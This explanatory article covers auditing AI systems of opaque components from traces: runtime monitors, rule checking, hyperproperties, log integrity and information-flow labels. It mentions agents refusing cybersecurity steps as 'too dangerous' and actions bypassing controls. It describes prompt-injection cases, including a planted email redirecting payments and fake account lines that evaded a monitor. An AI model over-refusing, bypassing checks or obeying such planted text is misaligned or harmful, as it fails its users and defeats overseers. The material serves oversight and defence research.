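# What the observable data flow of an AI system can show when its components are black boxes

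## AI systems built from opaque parts and the records they leave

Many AI systems consist of several models and ordinary programs that pass work to one another. A customer-service system, for example, may use one language model to classify a message, a second to draft the reply and a database program to look up the order. Each part, or component, takes inputs and returns outputs through a defined interface, such as a text prompt or a file in a fixed format. Large neural networks are usually black-box components, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot explain the computation in between. The system's data flow is the movement of data between components, files and tools, and software can record it at each hand-off. The ordered record of one run, called a trace, shows which component acted, what it received and returned, and which tools it called.

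An auditor examines traces and other evidence to judge a system after it has run. A monitor is a program or person that reads a trace, sometimes during the run, and gives a verdict or blocks an action. When the components are black boxes, both have to reason from the data those components pass to each other.

### How a system of several components works

The simplest way to build such a system is to call one model many times. Chen, Davis and colleagues, in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, use the term "compound AI systems" for designs that make many model calls where earlier ones made a single call. Their examples include Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 and AlphaGeometry. One common arrangement asks a model the same question several times and takes a vote among the answers. Other systems divide the work among components. A router, which may be a model or a few lines of code, chooses which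 component handles a request. Ordinary code, which developers call a scaffold, assembles each prompt, passes one component's output to the next and runs the tools. An agent is a model that works in a loop and chooses its own next step.

To use a tool, a language model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The application around the model executes the request and sends back the result. Because the request is data outside the model, the application can log it before executing it. Some tools run on the model provider's servers, and the operator's record of those calls depends on what the provider passes back.

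Consider a company that has automated its payments. A supplier sends an invoice for £4,800. A router sends the invoice to an extraction model, which writes the supplier's details and the total into a structured file. An assessment model reads the file and writes a memo on whether the company should pay. A payment tool, an ordinary program connected to the company's bank, then pays the supplier £48,000. If the operator records everything, the trace of this run looks roughly like this:

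| Step | Component | What it received | What it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router | The invoice; descriptions of the available models | The choice of the extraction model |
| 2 | Extraction model | The invoice; instructions on which fields to extract | A structured file with supplier, invoice number, bank account and total |
| 3 | Assessment model | The structured file; instructions for assessing payments | A memo |
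| 4 | Payment tool | Payee, bank account and amount, as arguments of the call | Confirmation of a payment of £48,000 |

### What a trace contains

Most tracing software builds the record from spans. Each span describes one operation, with a start time, an end time and a status, and it can have a parent, the operation that led to it. In *A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing engine for agents, the top span represents the whole run and the spans beneath it represent progressively more specific activities. The invoice run would have a top span and at least four others. Real traces are often longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which covers locating faults from such records, says a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans and gives 64 for a representative run of one database assistant. It also says that model calls and tool calls alone provide too little information for diagnosis.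 Its traces include the identity of each agent, messages between agents, and the decisions of guardrails, which are checks that can stop or alter a step.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what the spans contain: the user's messages and the system's instructions, the model's responses and any reasoning text, tool calls and their results, terminal commands, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. It adds that a reader also needs the context of the run: the model's settings (including the temperature, which controls how random its output is), the limits on the run's length, the design of the scaffold and the tools on offer. In the invoice case, this means the version of each model, the exact instructions and the list of options from which the router chose. Without that list, an auditor cannot tell whether the router chose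 a model poorly or had only one available.

A trace can contain more than it does by default. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording the operations of distributed software, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* extend it to model calls. They recommend that a span include the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) in the prompt, but they make the chat history sent to the model an opt-in field. An operator who records only the recommended fields will know how long the assessment model's prompt was but have no copy of it. The conventions still have the status "Development", so they may change.

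Some schemes store a hash instead of the text itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) makes both the hash of a model's input and a short preview of it optional fields. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the model received a particular prompt, but only if they have a copy of that prompt.

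Vendors' formats also differ in how much of a decision a reader can reconstruct from them. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applied a common schema to one worked example from each of six formats and found that completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7% on a strict count. Amazon's format has record types for routing and guardrails, and OpenAI's covers hand-offs between agents, while Anthropic's leaves tool calls inside the message history, where the reader has to pick them out. The reasoning behind the decision was the only gap that did not depend on the format. Because a single author classified the examples, which were demonstrations, the results are better evidence that formats differ than of how much they differ in production.

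Even a complete set of spans may be split across several logs. The operations system in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) records enough for an engineer to trace a wrong answer to the routing choice, tool or model that caused it, but each agent has its own log, so following one request requires combining several of them. Status fields also need careful reading, because a web service's success code is no evidence of correctness, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out. The payment tool would report success whether the amount was £4,800 or £48,000, because the bank accepted the payment in both cases.

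Entries in a trace also differ in reliability. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates relations that the software logged, relations that a person or model inferred afterwards, and relations that the agent declared about itself. For example, the scaffold logs that the assessment model received the structured file. An auditor might then infer that the file's total justifies the memo's recommendation. If the memo contains the sentence "the total matches the purchase order", that is a declaration, which is the weakest evidence of the three. Wang and colleagues also found few reports that the systems they reviewed protect traces against later alteration. Without that protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it, and an outside auditor will often receive it from the company under audit. Much of the observability work in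 the survey had not passed peer review, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating their selection as exhaustive.

### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can learn depends first on how much of this material they get. An auditor with output access sees only what leaves the system, which in the invoice case is a bank statement showing a payment of £48,000. Anyone who also has the supplier's invoice can tell that the amount is wrong, but not where the error occurred.

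With trace access, the auditor can see the inputs and outputs of every component, and so can open the structured file, the memo and the payment call and compare the amount at each hand-off. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on 40 cybersecurity challenges, ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. The scores alone would have suggested a lack of skill, but in some transcripts the agent declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so even with trace access, it is still hard to read thousands of traces accurately.

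Replay access is trace access plus the ability to rerun the recorded case from a chosen step, often with one input or output changed. The auditor could change the total in the structured file, rerun the assessment model and see whether the memo changes. Wang and colleagues explain that a log records that a component produced a message, but not whether the outcome would have differed without it. Settling that counterfactual question takes replay, the removal of an input or a similar test, except where the scaffold itself starts a step in response to an event, because the step then depends on the event by construction. For replay, the operator must also keep the same model versions and settings available and replace the payment tool with a dummy. A single rerun is weak evidence because models sample their output at random.

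### The case for legibility through modularity

The hope that systems of this kind are easier to oversee than one large model predates today's language model agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could take the form of many task-focused services instead of a single general agent. He assumed that the neural networks inside these services would stay opaque, but argued that the system could still be transparent at a higher level, because developers can control what enters each component and can choose to monitor the information that flows between components.

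The argument is strongest for missing information. A component cannot pass on information that was absent from its inputs in both training and use, however strangely the components encode their messages to one another. If the structured file leaves out the supplier's name, the assessment model has no direct means of favouring a supplier by name. Drexler allows that inference blurs such limits, and the model might infer the supplier from the format of the invoice number. The condition about training is harder to meet, because a general-purpose language model also draws on what it absorbed from a vast body of text, while a trace covers only what it received during one run. The argument therefore holds well for the total on a particular new invoice but hardly applies to general knowledge.

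Drexler also expected that a component would reliably lack abilities far from its task. A translation system, for example, would be unable to steer a vehicle. This expectation fits specialised networks, but it fits less well when the extraction model in an invoice system is a general language model that can also write code or draft an e-mail. Two of his other suggestions do not depend on specialisation. Developers can test a component separately before building it into a larger system, and a monitor can track which services a system calls. A request for help with neurotoxins from a food-production system should raise an alarm even if nobody understands how the system plans.

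Some alignment researchers have made a similar case for language model agents. Such an agent works in steps that a person can read and judge individually. Dividing the work into steps also lets developers reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models, so less of the work happens inside any one opaque network. Critics doubt that the readable steps will last, because they expect the fastest progress to come from training a model end to end on long tasks and rewarding the final result. That would move the planning from the hand-offs between steps into the model. Defenders reply that written-out reasoning and tool use already improve performance, and that the gain may grow. A middle position is to divide the work into steps to get better results, then train a single model to reproduce those results, though the new model's trace no longer contains the steps.

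The disagreement is about where the important decisions will take place, which can differ between systems. In the invoice system, a designer could merge extraction and assessment into one model, perhaps with better accuracy. That would remove the structured file, which is the only record of the total at any step between the invoice and the memo. Dividing a system into parts also does not by itself confine a fault to the part where it began. Makers of safety-critical software rely on partitioning and on contracts between components for that.

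### What hand-off records add to a black-box audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the main reasons for doubting that external observation is enough. It defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activations and the ability to retrain it. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the inner workings. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and details of deployment.

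There are several arguments against black-box audits. The possible inputs are too many to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The choice of test inputs biases the results, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs without fixing the flaw. Models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to reflect how the models reached them. Auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they cannot, for example, tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from an output filter. Finally, observing a failure from outside gives little guidance on how to fix it.

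Access to traces removes the objection about separate parts. An auditor of the invoice system can examine the extraction model through its own inputs and outputs and, if there is a filter, can see what reached it and what it let through. Traces also help somewhat with repair, because a developer who knows at which hand-off the amount changed knows which component to work on, though not what to change inside it. Traces from ordinary operation avoid the bias of hand-picked tests because they contain the cases the system actually met, but for the same reason they will contain few rare or hostile cases.

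In Casper and colleagues' terms, trace access is a kind of grey-box access to the whole system, although each model within it remains a black box. The recorded configuration also provides some outside-the-box information. In one respect, trace access is more limited than the black-box access they criticise, because an auditor with only stored traces cannot give the system new inputs. Replay access restores that ability and extends it to individual components.

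The objections about untested inputs and unreliable explanations now apply to each component instead of the whole system. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee the behaviour of a black box without further assumptions. In their example, an auditor wants to show that a model does not tailor its answers to a user's politics. With only black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers that show no sign of tailoring. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether the user's politics are detectable in the model's internal representations, and if they are not, that is much stronger evidence. A record of hand-offs can provide evidence of the same kind without opening the model if it shows that the component never received the user's politics or anything that implies them. If the component did receive that information, the record cannot replace the white-box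 test.

An auditor with the full trace of the £48,000 payment would have five questions:

- Did the run keep the company's rules, for instance a rule that a person must approve any payment above £10,000?
- What could have influenced the payment: the total on the invoice, other text in the invoice, or something that entered from elsewhere?
- Do the memo and the router's choice mean what they seem to mean?
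- Which component was responsible for the wrong amount, and at which step?
- How often does this system pay a wrong amount?

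## Checking whether a rule was kept

Some rules refer only to recorded events (which actions took place, in what order and with what values). The invoice company's rule that a person must approve any payment above £10,000 is an example. An auditor can check such a rule without knowing anything about the models involved, because whether the events break the rule doesn't depend on the computation that produced them.

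### A rule as a state machine

A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and particular events move it from one state to another. The approval rule needs three. The machine starts in "no approval". When a person approves the payment, it moves to "approved" and stays there. If a payment above £10,000 comes while the machine is still in "no approval", it moves to "violated", which it can never leave. All other events leave the state as it was. The trace of the £48,000 payment moves the machine like this:

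| Step | Recorded event | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The router chooses the extraction model | No approval | No approval |
| 2 | The extraction model returns the structured file | No approval | No approval |
| 3 | The assessment model returns the memo | No approval | No approval |
| 4 | The payment tool receives a call for £48,000 | No approval | Violated |

Nothing in the first three steps counts as an approval. Even a memo that recommends the payment doesn't count, because it comes from a model and the rule requires a person's approval. The machine needs only two kinds of record, approvals and the amounts in payment calls. An auditor can run it on the stored trace afterwards, or a monitor can run it live and block a payment call that would break the rule before the tool executes it.

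This version of the rule has a gap. Suppose a manager had looked at the supplier's invoice and approved a payment of £4,800. The machine would then have been in "approved" at step 4 and would have let the £48,000 through. A better version remembers the payee and amount of each approval and accepts only a payment that matches. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write rules like this in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. In their notation, the improved rule would be:

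□ ∀p, m. (pay(p, m) ∧ m > 10,000 → ◆ approved(p, m))

The formula means that at every point in the run (□), for every payee p and amount m, if the system pays p an amount m above £10,000, then a person approved that amount for that payee at some earlier point (◆).

A rule that uses earlier steps in the run can also distinguish payments that look identical as single calls. Kekatos and colleagues give an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark with hostile instructions planted in the material an agent reads. In two runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that also appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, an email contains an instruction to "pay the March difference" to an account that appears only in that email. A rule that flags any transfer to a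 payee absent from earlier account data flags the attacked run but not the legitimate one.

Kekatos and colleagues compared this rule with one that flags every transfer, using the benchmark's banking tasks. The more specific rule flagged 24% of legitimate runs instead of 44%, but it also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%. Although the comparison included only 25 legitimate runs, the pattern held when they pooled 700 from many models. In that pool, the more specific rule did not flag 75 runs that the cruder one flagged.

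The rule itself may still be wrong. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, calls writing a realistic policy tedious and error-prone. Its remedy is to let the user state a goal for the policy, such as that secret data never reaches the agent, and then look for a machine-checked proof that the policy meets that goal over traces of any length. This search would have exposed the £4,800 gap only if someone had stated that the approved and paid amounts must match.

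### What a watching monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule for which every violation happens within a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by anything later in the run. The approval rule is a safety property, because once the money has gone out without approval, a later approval does not change the order of events.

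Schneider argues that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has three limits. It observes one run, so it can enforce only trace properties, which are rules that each run satisfies or violates by itself. It has no access to future events, so if it halts a run after a certain sequence of events, it must halt every run that starts with that sequence, including any that would have gone on to satisfy the rule. It also has to act after a finite number of events.

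The result is an upper limit, since a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce every safety property. For example, "The company answers every complaint within two working days" is a safety property because a run violates it at the moment the deadline passes. The monitor cannot enforce it because halting the system does not produce an answer.

*VIGIL* (2026), which presents an enforcement system for agents' packaged skills, notes that later approaches to enforcement go beyond halting. ContrAgent, the system Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo describe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), can also redirect a call to a safer tool or refer it to a person. It can require the agent's next action to be a particular call and reject anything else, but it cannot make the agent act.

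### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Runtime verification is the study of how to check running systems against formal rules. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) sets out the three verdicts a monitor can return. It may return "satisfied" only if every possible continuation of the observed behavior would satisfy the rule, and "violated" only if every continuation would violate it. Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".

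After each of the first three steps of the invoice run, the approval rule is undecided, because the next event might be an approval or a payment. Step 4 violates it. If a manager had approved first, the simple version of the rule would have been satisfied at that moment, because no later event can put a payment before the first approval. The version that matches payees and amounts stays undecided until the run ends, because the next payment might lack a matching approval.

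"Every complaint is eventually answered" is harder to check. A complaint still unanswered when the record ends may be answered later, and a company that has answered every complaint so far may ignore the next one. No finite record of a system that keeps running can therefore show whether the rule holds, and such a rule is called non-monitorable. Its two parts are easier to check separately. A monitor can confirm "an answer eventually comes" once an answer appears in the record, and can refute "at no point is a complaint unanswered" once an unanswered complaint appears.

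The company can get round this by setting a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property but requires reliable timestamps. Alternatively, the auditor can treat the record as closed at an agreed point. ContrAgent takes this second approach. If a rule requires a confirmation after each refund, the obligation stays pending during the session, and the monitor sends the agent a reminder at the end. If the confirmation still does not come, that counts as a failure. The verdict then covers whether the confirmation came before the session closed, which is a narrower requirement than the original one.

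An auditor cannot check "the payment was justified" from the record, however long they wait, because no recorded event corresponds to being justified. They can instead check whether the amount paid equals the total in the structured file, whether that total equals the one on the invoice, and whether the invoice matches a purchase order. A state machine can make each of these comparisons once ordinary software has put the values in comparable fields. But if the extraction model had wrongly written £48,000 into the file and that amount had been paid, the first comparison would still succeed. All three could succeed even if the goods on the invoice never arrived.

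Two groups tested rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent sessions that people labelled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, such as requiring approval before any irreversible action, which flagged 24% of the unsafe sessions and 16% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from R-Judge's list of risks and caught 87% of the unsafe sessions. Of the sessions they flagged, 97% were unsafe. Rules written for a known set of risks can evidently catch far more, but rules drawn from a benchmark's own categories may do worse on other data. Both groups attribute most or all of their misses to cases where safety depends on what a text means, as with unsafe advice, rather than on the sequence of actions.

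### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements can only be checked by comparing runs. Suppose the company wants its payment decisions to be independent of the supplier's name. Approving one invoice from the supplier Alder or refusing one from the supplier Birch doesn't violate this requirement on its own. The company violates it only when two invoices that differ only in the supplier's name get different decisions, so an observer needs two runs to see a violation.

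Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, and a system has it if the set of all runs it can produce is one of those sets. A limit on average response time across runs is a hyperproperty, since no single slow run breaks it. Another is noninterference, which requires that changing a protected input never changes a given output.

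A pair of runs can refute the requirement about names, but no number of matching pairs can confirm it, because the next pair might differ. In ordinary operation the auditor may not have a suitable pair, since real invoices seldom differ only in the name. With replay access, the auditor can create one by changing the name. But because models sample their output at random, one differing pair violates the strict requirement but does not show that the name caused the difference.

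Other hyperproperties require that for every run there exists another run of a certain kind. Suppose the company publishes each week whether it has paid a supplier or is late, without giving the supplier's name, and wants to keep outsiders from working out which supplier is which. It could require that for every run there is another run with a different supplier and the same published statuses. Imagine that the auditor has records of two runs:

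| Run | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Paid | Late | Paid |
| Birch | Paid | Late | Late |

After two weeks, the two runs match, so each is the other's required counterpart. In week 3 they diverge, and neither has a counterpart in the record. The auditor still cannot call the requirement violated, because the system may also produce a run for a third supplier with the statuses paid, late, paid, and another run that matches Birch's. If the two runs had agreed in week 3, the auditor could not have called the requirement satisfied either, because they might diverge in week 4 or a new supplier's run might have no match.

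Stucki and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Their Theorem 1 covers requirements of the form

∀π ∃π′ □F(π, π′)

which means that for every run π there exists a run π′ such that the comparison F holds between the two at every step. The theorem states that such a requirement is non-monitorable for a black box if and only if F is both non-reflexive and serial. Non-reflexive means that at least one possible event fails the comparison with itself. Serial means that for every possible event there is some possible event that passes the comparison with it. In the example, F is "different supplier, same status". It is non-reflexive because no supplier differs from itself, and serial because any status could also belong to another supplier.

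The proof generalises the example in the table. Any finite set of recorded runs is consistent with both a system that violates the requirement and one that satisfies it. In the first system, the only runs are the recorded ones, extended to the same length and then all given the same next event, one that fails the comparison with itself. None of these runs has a counterpart, so the requirement fails. The second system can produce every conceivable run. Because F is serial, a counterpart to each run can be built event by event, so the requirement holds. A monitor with no other information can therefore never reach a verdict.

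If F lacks either feature, a verdict becomes possible. If F is reflexive, every run can serve as its own counterpart, so the requirement holds trivially. If F is not serial, some event has no possible match, so a single run containing that event refutes the requirement.

This proof relies heavily on the black-box assumption, which allows the system to produce any run. Partial knowledge of the system rules some runs out. If the company's configuration shows that Alder and Birch are its only suppliers and that the system runs once for each, no further run can supply the missing counterpart. The week 3 mismatch then proves that the requirement is violated. Stucki and colleagues call monitoring that uses such partial knowledge grey-box monitoring.

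One privacy requirement is that a program should collect only data it uses. Suppose a program receives two numbers and returns the first. A monitor with access only to inputs and outputs records that (1, 1) and (1, 2) both give 1. This doesn't establish that the program ignores the second number, which might affect the output when the first number is different. A monitor that can analyse the program's code can determine that the second number never affects the output, and report a violation.

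Even so, the knowledge helps more with refuting compliance than with confirming it. If the program did use both inputs and there were infinitely many possible inputs, this monitor could not confirm compliance from any finite set of runs. Automatic analysis also cannot settle the question for every program, so a careful monitor must sometimes return "undecided". In a system built around language models, most of the usable knowledge comes from the ordinary code around them, such as a router's list of options or a file format that permits only two statuses.

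### Whether the record is complete

Both kinds of verdict can be wrong if the record leaves out a relevant event. An unrecorded payment can hide a violation, and a rule can look broken when an approval was given but not recorded. In the invoice case, a director might have approved the £48,000 over the phone, so the trace proves a violation only if the rule requires approvals to be entered in the system.

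Complete mediation would justify relying on the record. It means that every action passes through a checkpoint that records it and that the component cannot bypass. Installing a checkpoint does not guarantee this. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compared the decisions that agent controls logged with an independent record from the operating system, and found that in every run some actions took effect without passing the control's check. In the invoice case, an auditor can similarly compare the trace with the company's bank statement. A payment that appears only on the statement bypassed the checkpoint.

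The auditor also needs to know who wrote each entry. Wang and colleagues distinguish what software logged from what an agent declared about itself. If a state machine accepts the sentence "the finance director has approved this" from a model's memo, it is checking only what the model wrote. The approval should come from the program the director uses to give it.

Hostile text can cause the same problem. Kekatos and colleagues took runs that their payee rule had flagged and added one line to the material, formatted like an entry in an address book or account record. The rule stopped flagging 94% of those runs. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines got past the new version, and it caught just as many of the original attacks. It would still fail if an attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

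*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, no verdict is possible, however many events the log contains. For example, a log of every action cannot show whether a rule about approvals was kept if it never recorded who approved what. Runtime verification also has an "undecided" verdict, but further events may resolve that one.

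Recorded traces can lack the events that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues found no approvals in 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs, so the rule "no payment before approval" flags every payment in them, legitimate or not. The benchmark is designed so that each agent receives one message from the user and then works alone, with nobody to approve anything. The runs also had no timestamps, so the researchers could not test any rule with a deadline. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policies require confirmation before a change, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission from the user before the agent changed anything.

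Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event. The familiar ones are the time, the actor, the tool, the action, its object and its recipient. The others are the source of the data, an approval identifier, a session identifier, the state of the system before and after, and how far to trust the source. They point out that software can record all of these with little overhead when an agent calls a tool.

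Finally, someone may change the record afterwards. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. This protection also mattered in older systems, such as the British Post Office's Horizon, where the supplier's staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

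In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) stress that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true. A session that never reached the logging software leaves no entry to sign, so they warn against treating a missing record as a pass. They also argue that the log store and the signing key must be outside the reach of the agent's tools. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and their paper describes a design without reporting how it performs in use.

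### What complete records would take

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence on how far current systems are from keeping records of this quality. First, they ran a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, on six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Of the total, 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the count doesn't measure gaps in logging or how many of the projects' actions an auditor could reconstruct.

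The second piece of evidence is a test of a checkpoint placed between the model and its tools. The checkpoint checks every call against the rules, can hold a call for a person's decision, and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, whereas a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The delay is therefore not a serious obstacle to mediation. The checkpoint also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The test does not show that a checkpoint covers every route by which an agent can act, which is the harder part of complete mediation.

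The third is an attempt to recover information without logs. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts the agent's word choice in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which part of the final text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, attribution fell to 21–24%, while the comparison methods reached at most about 4%. Even perfect attribution would not help with the approval rule, because it might show that the assessment model wrote the memo but not whether a manager approved the payment.

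All three pieces of evidence come from tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves, and the group has not yet done a complete audit of one deployed system.

### Enforcing rules at run time

ContrAgent illustrates what enforcement can achieve when the rules are clear and the tool calls pass through the monitor. A developer translates a written policy into temporal logic, or a language model does and a person reviews the result. The software turns each rule into a state machine and checks every proposed call against all of them. In one example, a refund needs prior approval and must not exceed $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the monitor rejects the call and sends back a message naming the rule, so the agent can try something else.

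Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which measures whether an agent follows standard procedures in seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Some tasks are permissible under the procedure and others are not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per setting, the average results were:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task (median) |
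|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model also stopped most forbidden tasks, but they refused many permitted ones. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also objects that a model used to judge calls cannot guarantee compliance. A state machine gives the same result on the same trace every time, whichever model proposed the call. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

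These results are most convincing as a test of enforcement. Xiao and colleagues built their rules from the benchmark's own published procedures, so the experiment shows little about how well anyone could formalise a vague company policy. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

Other measurements are mixed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks before each action can raise an agent's success rate by stopping it from silently corrupting data it needs later. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested rule-based gates on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench and found no significant effect. A gate can make a difference only where the agent would otherwise break the rule, so its value depends on the agent and the task.

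Checking rules after the fact can also change how good an agent looks. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to recorded τ²-bench runs, which the benchmark scores only by outcome. Depending on the setting, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome on all four attempts for 25–60% of tasks, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. In 97–99% of its successful runs, it wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which all three policies forbid. This is a violation, but a much less serious one than an unapproved payment, and readers couldn't see that difference if an auditor reported only the number of violations.

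### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12(1) of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 14 separately requires that people be able to oversee such a system while it is in use, so keeping logs alone does not satisfy that requirement.

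These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation. A system that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably belong to neither group.

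Kainan and Hershman note that the Act does not define a format for the record of an agent's session. A provider could therefore log every tool call for the life of a system without recording who approved what, and an auditor then could not check whether the approval rule was kept.

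## Tracing what could have influenced an action

An auditor who has checked the £48,000 payment against the company's rules still needs to know what could have caused it. A trace can rule out some causes with certainty, because a component cannot use data that never reached it. Suppose the company processed an invoice from a second supplier that morning. If no component in the £48,000 run received that invoice, or anything derived from it, the auditor can conclude that its contents did not affect the payment, without understanding any of the models.

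The auditor starts from the second invoice and follows every recorded hand-off forwards, marking each component that received the invoice or the output of a marked component. An unmarked component could not have used the invoice's data unless its model had been trained on that data. The auditor has to trace decisions as well as content. If a router reads an invoice to choose which model runs next, the invoice has influenced the result even if the chosen model never receives any of the invoice's text. Shared memory and files also count as hand-offs, and if the trace omits them, a component can look isolated when it is not.

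A trace is much weaker evidence that something influenced an action than that it didn't. The extraction model received the whole invoice, so the total, the payment terms or a note at the bottom could each have influenced the structured file, but the trace doesn't show which did.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the idea of "no influence" a formal definition in 1982, under the name noninterference. Take two runs whose starting data differ only in a protected part. The system satisfies noninterference if the difference never shows in the output that an observer can see:

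d₁ =ₗ d₂ ⟹ out(d₁) =ₗ out(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two sets of starting data, and =ₗ means that they agree on everything visible to the observer.

Noninterference can express secrecy or integrity. For secrecy, the input is confidential and the output is public, so changing the company's bank balance should never change an e-mail to a supplier. For integrity, the input is text from outsiders and the output is an action that matters, so rewording the note at the bottom of an invoice should never change who receives the money.

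Language models sample their output at random. For them, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on securing multi-agent systems, describes a version by Garby, Gordon and Sands that compares the probabilities of the visible outcomes instead. This version ignores differences in whether the program finishes.

If no route leads from the protected data to a component, changing that data cannot change the component's output or its probabilities. This property, called noninterference, holds whatever the component computes, even if the component is an opaque neural network. The component's output is f(x, r), where x is the data it received and r is the randomness of its sampling. Neither x nor r depends on the protected data y, so the output does not either.

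### Labels along the invoice run

Following every item by hand is impractical, so software attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to anything derived from that data. Dorothy Denning set out the standard scheme in 1976. The labels have an order, written ⊑, from less restricted to more restricted. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restricted label that is at least as restricted as both. Data derived from two sources takes the join of their labels.

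The simplest scale for trust has two values, with trusted ⊑ untrusted, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For secrecy, a label can list the people who may read the data. The join of two labels is then the overlap of their lists, because a person may read something derived from two sources only if they may read both.

Suppose the assessment model in the invoice system also looks up the company's purchase order. The labels would combine like this:

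| Data | Derived from | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | – | Trusted | Anyone |
| Invoice | – | Untrusted | Finance staff, supplier |
| Structured file | Invoice, instructions | Untrusted | Finance staff, supplier |
| Purchase order | – | Trusted | Finance staff, purchasing staff |
| Memo | Structured file, purchase order, instructions | Untrusted | Finance staff |

The memo is untrusted because one of its sources is untrusted. Only finance staff may read it, since they are the only group on both lists. The supplier may not read it, even if the memo repeats nothing from the purchase order. The labels don't depend on the memo's apparent content, so they would also cover a message hidden in its wording.

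### How FIDES checks a tool call

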